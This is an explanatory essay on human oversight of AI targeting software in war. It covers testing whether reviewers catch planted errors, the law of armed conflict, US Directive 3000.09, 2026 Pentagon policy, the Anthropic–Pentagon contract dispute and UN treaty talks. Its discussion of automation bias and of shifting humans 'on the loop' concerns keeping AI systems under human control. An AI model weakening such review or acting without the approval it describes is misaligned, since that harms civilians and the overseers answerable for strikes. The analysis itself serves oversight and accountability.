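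The scoring has to distinguish good judgement from agreement with the software. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measures how often screeners accept the software's alarms and how often they accept its all-clears. A screener could score 100 per cent on both by agreeing with everything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a better standard, which is people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Testers should count how often people accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones. They should also remove some of the boxes the software draws around objects, to see whether people still find an unmarked launcher or school.

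Tests also need a group that works without the software. Without that comparison, the meals experiment would have made forcing look like a complete success, even though people still caught fewer errors than they would have alone.

The test also needs enough planted errors to show how often crews miss them. If crews miss one error in ten, they have about a 4 per cent chance (0.9³⁰) of catching 30 in a row. A perfect score on 30 errors is therefore fairly strong evidence that they miss fewer than one in ten, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. But the planted errors have to be rare, or the crews will stay unusually alert. At one error per 100 recommendations, planting 30 errors takes 3,000 recommendations. At four recommendations an hour, that is 750 hours of work, or about 94 eight-hour shifts.

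Such a test is expensive, but fielding the system and learning its error rate from strikes would be much worse. The test will probably understate the error rate, because people try harder when they know they are being tested than they do several weeks into a war.

Testers should repeat the trial at several decision rates, with half the crews starting slowly and half starting fast, so that practice doesn't distort the comparison. They should include night shifts and a failing datalink, and time how long crews take to stop a strike. If crews catch 90 per cent of errors at four decisions an hour but only half at twelve, the commander can use these results to set the hourly limit and estimate how many more errors crews would miss if the campaign exceeded it.

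## What do law and military rules require of the human?

A commander can estimate how many errors her reviewers miss by testing them, but no law or military rule specifies how many she may accept. The law of armed conflict requires her to judge each attack on the information she can reasonably get. US policy also requires human judgment in the use of weapons, but it barely covers the software that proposes targets.

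### The law of armed conflict

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its core rules bind them as customary law, which comes from the consistent practice of states.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The drilling company's compound stopped meeting that definition when the army moved out, even though the database still listed it as a depot.

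Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people a bomb would kill, but there is no common unit for comparing those deaths with the value of a destroyed launcher, so someone has to make a moral judgement. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on whether the target has been identified correctly.

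The rule on precautions is the most demanding for people who use targeting software. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide can check very little, while a staff that has had a depot on file for years can check a lot. Better software can therefore increase a commander's duties. Once a program can compare old and new pictures of a site in minutes, a staff that skips the comparison will find it harder to argue that the check was not feasible.

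When there is doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian and must presume that a house, school or similar building is not in military use. The Pentagon long denied that customary law contained such a presumption, but adopted a version of it in its 2023 revision of the *Law of War Manual*. The law sets no percentage at which doubt ends. A label that reads "missile launcher, 92%" doesn't resolve the doubt, because the figure may not account for how rare launchers are. The presumption also helps only if somebody has doubts, and a reviewer who sees the target listed as military in the official database may not have any.

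Lawyers judge a commander by what she knew or should have known at the time, not by the result. Suppose she approves 1,000 strikes and is rightly 99 per cent sure of each. About 10 will hit the wrong target, and all 10 may have been lawful. But if she learns that most of the errors come from old records, rechecking those records becomes an obvious precaution, and she can no longer call the next such error unforeseeable. For the same reason, the reported warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike could matter a great deal to a court.

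The ICRC and the US government agree that these duties fall on people, not machines, but disagree on how much a person must decide close to the time of an attack. The treaty was written for human attackers, and it does not expressly require someone to approve each strike.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It dates from 2012, and the Pentagon rewrote it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

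US officials have explained that "appropriate" deliberately sets no fixed level, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the place and the task. They also distinguish judgment from manual control. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, then let its software choose individual targets. This flexibility makes sense for a policy that covers both ship defences and loitering munitions, but it means an officer can't use the directive to determine whether 20 seconds is enough.

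The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The operator still counts as selecting a target even if software found it, ranked it and brought it to her attention.

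Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before the military fields them. The reviewers, who include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check things such as testing, legal review and whether the weapon will stop or request instructions if it can't stay within its limits. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need.

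| Example | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A munition that hunts for radars over a wide area, like Harpy | Autonomous | Required |
| An automatic defence against missiles at a base, with an operator who can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Exempt |
| A drone that homes in on a vehicle its operator has marked | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| A bomb dropped on a target that Maven proposed and an officer approved | Semi-autonomous, or not autonomous at all | Not required |

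Decision-support software such as Maven largely falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon and because the directive treats the officer who approves a proposed target as the person who selected it. The directive sets no minimum time for that approval and no standard for the evidence behind it. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI do cover such software, but their call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" is no more precise than the directive.

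A weapon's category can also depend on how officials interpret a single phrase. Suppose a pilot marks out a block of sky and orders her uncrewed wingman to attack everything in it. The wingman is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review if officials count that order as selecting a "specific target group", but otherwise it is an autonomous weapon.

The 2023 text is probably still in force. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July that the definitions needed an update, which implies that the 2023 ones were still in force then. No later revision has been publicly confirmed. Since late 2023, Congress has required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, but the notice need not be public.

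### What changed in 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy on 9 January. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause does not alter Directive 3000.09, but it prevents suppliers from adding their own limits. The only limits left are the law and the Pentagon's policies, which the Pentagon can change.

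*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. An order to move faster doesn't by itself relax the requirement for human judgment, but it puts pressure on the people who test and review new systems.

Later that month Bloomberg reported on a revision of US targeting doctrine, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). The fullest available summary is *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. According to Sputnik, people initiate actions under the current rules, but the doctrine describes a possible future move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. That would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The details are uncertain because Sputnik's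 wording is a translation and the outlet has an interest in making the US military look reckless.

Hegseth also wants to put the military's scattered drone programmes under an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

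The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly. The published wording does not mention human judgment, though readers might not expect it to in a statement about organisation and supply. The memo told the services to set up career fields for robotics, which could improve oversight if it keeps operators in the job long enough to become proficient. Hawley complained that Patriot crews rarely stayed that long.

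### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, were already in a dispute over the "any lawful use" clause. The company's terms had always barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company dropped most of them but kept those two.

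Anthropic does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but argued that today's AI is not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary guardrails do not exist. He also said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability.

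The Pentagon's case is mainly about who decides how the military uses AI. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objects to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations" after its product has become part of military systems. Pentagon officials also feared that Anthropic might make its software stop working. They cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

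Each side has a good argument. Elected officials answer to voters for a war and know things about an operation that a supplier does not. But a company that trains a model usually knows more about how the model fails, and a commander who has to verify targets needs that knowledge. Anthropic's restriction was a weak safeguard. According to the court in California, it existed only in the contract, and the company could neither enforce it technically nor see directly how the military used Claude. Still, the Pentagon could not waive it on its own. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so "any lawful use" includes them.

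After Anthropic refused the clause in February, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk and began removing Claude from its systems. Two courts have since reached different results, under different laws:

- On 27 August the court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and set aside one designation. It found that the company had no backdoor access to Claude once the military had deployed it. It also stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.
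- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority did not require a bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI that stays "trapped in amber".

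Neither ruling depended on whether AI can safely control a weapon. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request. Meanwhile, the designation that the decision upheld remains in force.

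Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that any company that replaces Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, other suppliers will hesitate to refuse a use even when they know their model is bad at it.

### Britain, NATO and China

Other powers use similar language with different gaps.

| | Main position | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
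| United States | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | How much is appropriate |
| Britain | Opposes weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" | What each context requires |
| NATO | Six principles, including clear human responsibility and the ability to switch a system off | How each member applies them |
| China | Would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons | Nearly every weapon that a person can stop |

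Britain's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, allows human involvement to come from limits set beforehand as well as from live supervision, so the British and American positions are close in practice. In 2021 NATO adopted principles that apply to AI in general, including decision-support software, but these are commitments rather than law.

China's position is less strict than it sounds. Its papers for the UN talks described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, a drone that hunts people but can be stopped would be acceptable. China would then give up very little, because few armed forces would want a weapon that nobody could stop. In 2018, China said it supported a ban on using fully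 autonomous weapons but not on developing them.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase appealed to many governments, partly because it was undefined. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by proposing two conditions.

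The tracking condition requires the people and machines in a system, taken together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of its designers and users and to the relevant facts around it. The drone that attacked the launcher beside the broken-down bus failed this condition because it could not respond to the officer's strong reason not to kill passengers.

Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also recognise that others may justly hold him or her responsible. The strike on the drilling rig probably fails this condition because no one involved was in a position to understand the whole process. The developer understood the software but knew nothing of the compound, the database clerk knew nothing of the strike, and the approving officer did not know how often the label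 was wrong.

A human in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet these conditions. A Patriot crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado, but the computer's criteria could not take into account that the aircraft was coming in to land. An anti-radar munition over a desert where all the radars belong to the enemy might meet both conditions, even though nobody approves its final target. The conditions therefore have an advantage over rules that only require someone to press a button.

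The account is harder to use before an attack than after one. Investigators can easily see that a drone should have responded to a bus, but a designer would have to list every such fact in advance. The US government objects instead to the word "control". A person can have complete control of a weapon and still use it carelessly. Some automated functions, such as guidance, also make a weapon more accurate by taking control away from the person. This objection mostly does not apply to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, because it does not require manual control.

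### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them.

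The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Member states agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The accord may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed the United States as well as Russia. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favourably.

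The states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid a Russian veto, but Russia, China and the United States have joined neither of those bans.

### For and against a binding treaty

Supporters of a new treaty argue that existing rules are too vague to restrain anyone. Words such as "feasible" and "appropriate" leave each government to judge itself, and a national policy can change with one signature. The ICRC has proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. The treaty would also limit the targets, area, duration and scale of attacks by all other autonomous weapons. Supporters also want to act before such weapons become common, as governments did in 1995 when they banned blinding laser weapons before any army had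 used them widely.

Opponents of a ban reply that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. They also doubt that anyone could verify a ban. An inspector can count missiles, but a software update could let a drone that once needed approval attack without it. Countries that obeyed the ban would then be at a disadvantage against those that cheated. Such treaties can also be fragile. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the mine ban because they feared Russia.

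The argument about verification is the strongest of these, but it is weaker than opponents suggest. Nobody inspects armies to check that they obey the rule on proportionality either, and that rule still affects training and planning in many of them. A treaty could also discourage companies from selling drones that hunt people, and make it easier to prosecute those who use them. It would do much less to stop a government that felt its survival was at stake.

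Most proposals would also not cover decision-support software. A ban on weapons that select their own targets would not have applied to Lavender or to the strike in Minab, because people approved those targets. Rules for such software would have to govern how people approve targets, for example by requiring recent evidence of how a building is used.

### Who answers for an error

A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, whether or not software contributed. This is the simplest way to assign responsibility, but it often has few consequences. In 1996, eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, without admitting legal liability.

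Individuals are harder to hold responsible because most war crimes require intent or, in some courts, recklessness. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after mistaking it for a building that the Taliban had seized. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that the crew had not known it was a hospital. An officer who attacks a building because an AI system wrongly labelled it a missile depot has a similar defence if they honestly believed the label.

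Commanders can be criminally liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and did not stop them. A program is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians and no person intended it, there may be nobody to convict, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that this makes such weapons unethical. Critics answer that a person chose to use the weapon, and that deploying it without knowing its error rate could be reckless.

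With decision-support software, there is always a person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system may absorb the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

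One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the coverage blamed them. Elish points out that years of automated flying had given them little practice for when the automation failed.

The Patriot cases only partly fit Elish's argument. An Army board recommended a reprimand for one officer, but nobody was disciplined over the F/A-18, and investigators cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado. Her cases show that blame can fall unfairly on an operator, but they don't show how often this happens. Blame can also shift away from the operator, as when officials named over-reliance on AI among the causes of the Minab strike. Sometimes the operator is at fault, like the officer on the Vincennes who did not check his own console.

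To divide responsibility fairly, investigators need to know who chose the threshold for a match, who set the number of approvals per hour and who decided not to recheck old records. Those people usually had more time to think than the officer at the screen. US law often protects the software company from liability if it built what the government specified and disclosed the dangers it knew of. An officer has a good defence if the log shows that she asked for a newer picture and her headquarters refused, and investigators can then question whoever refused.
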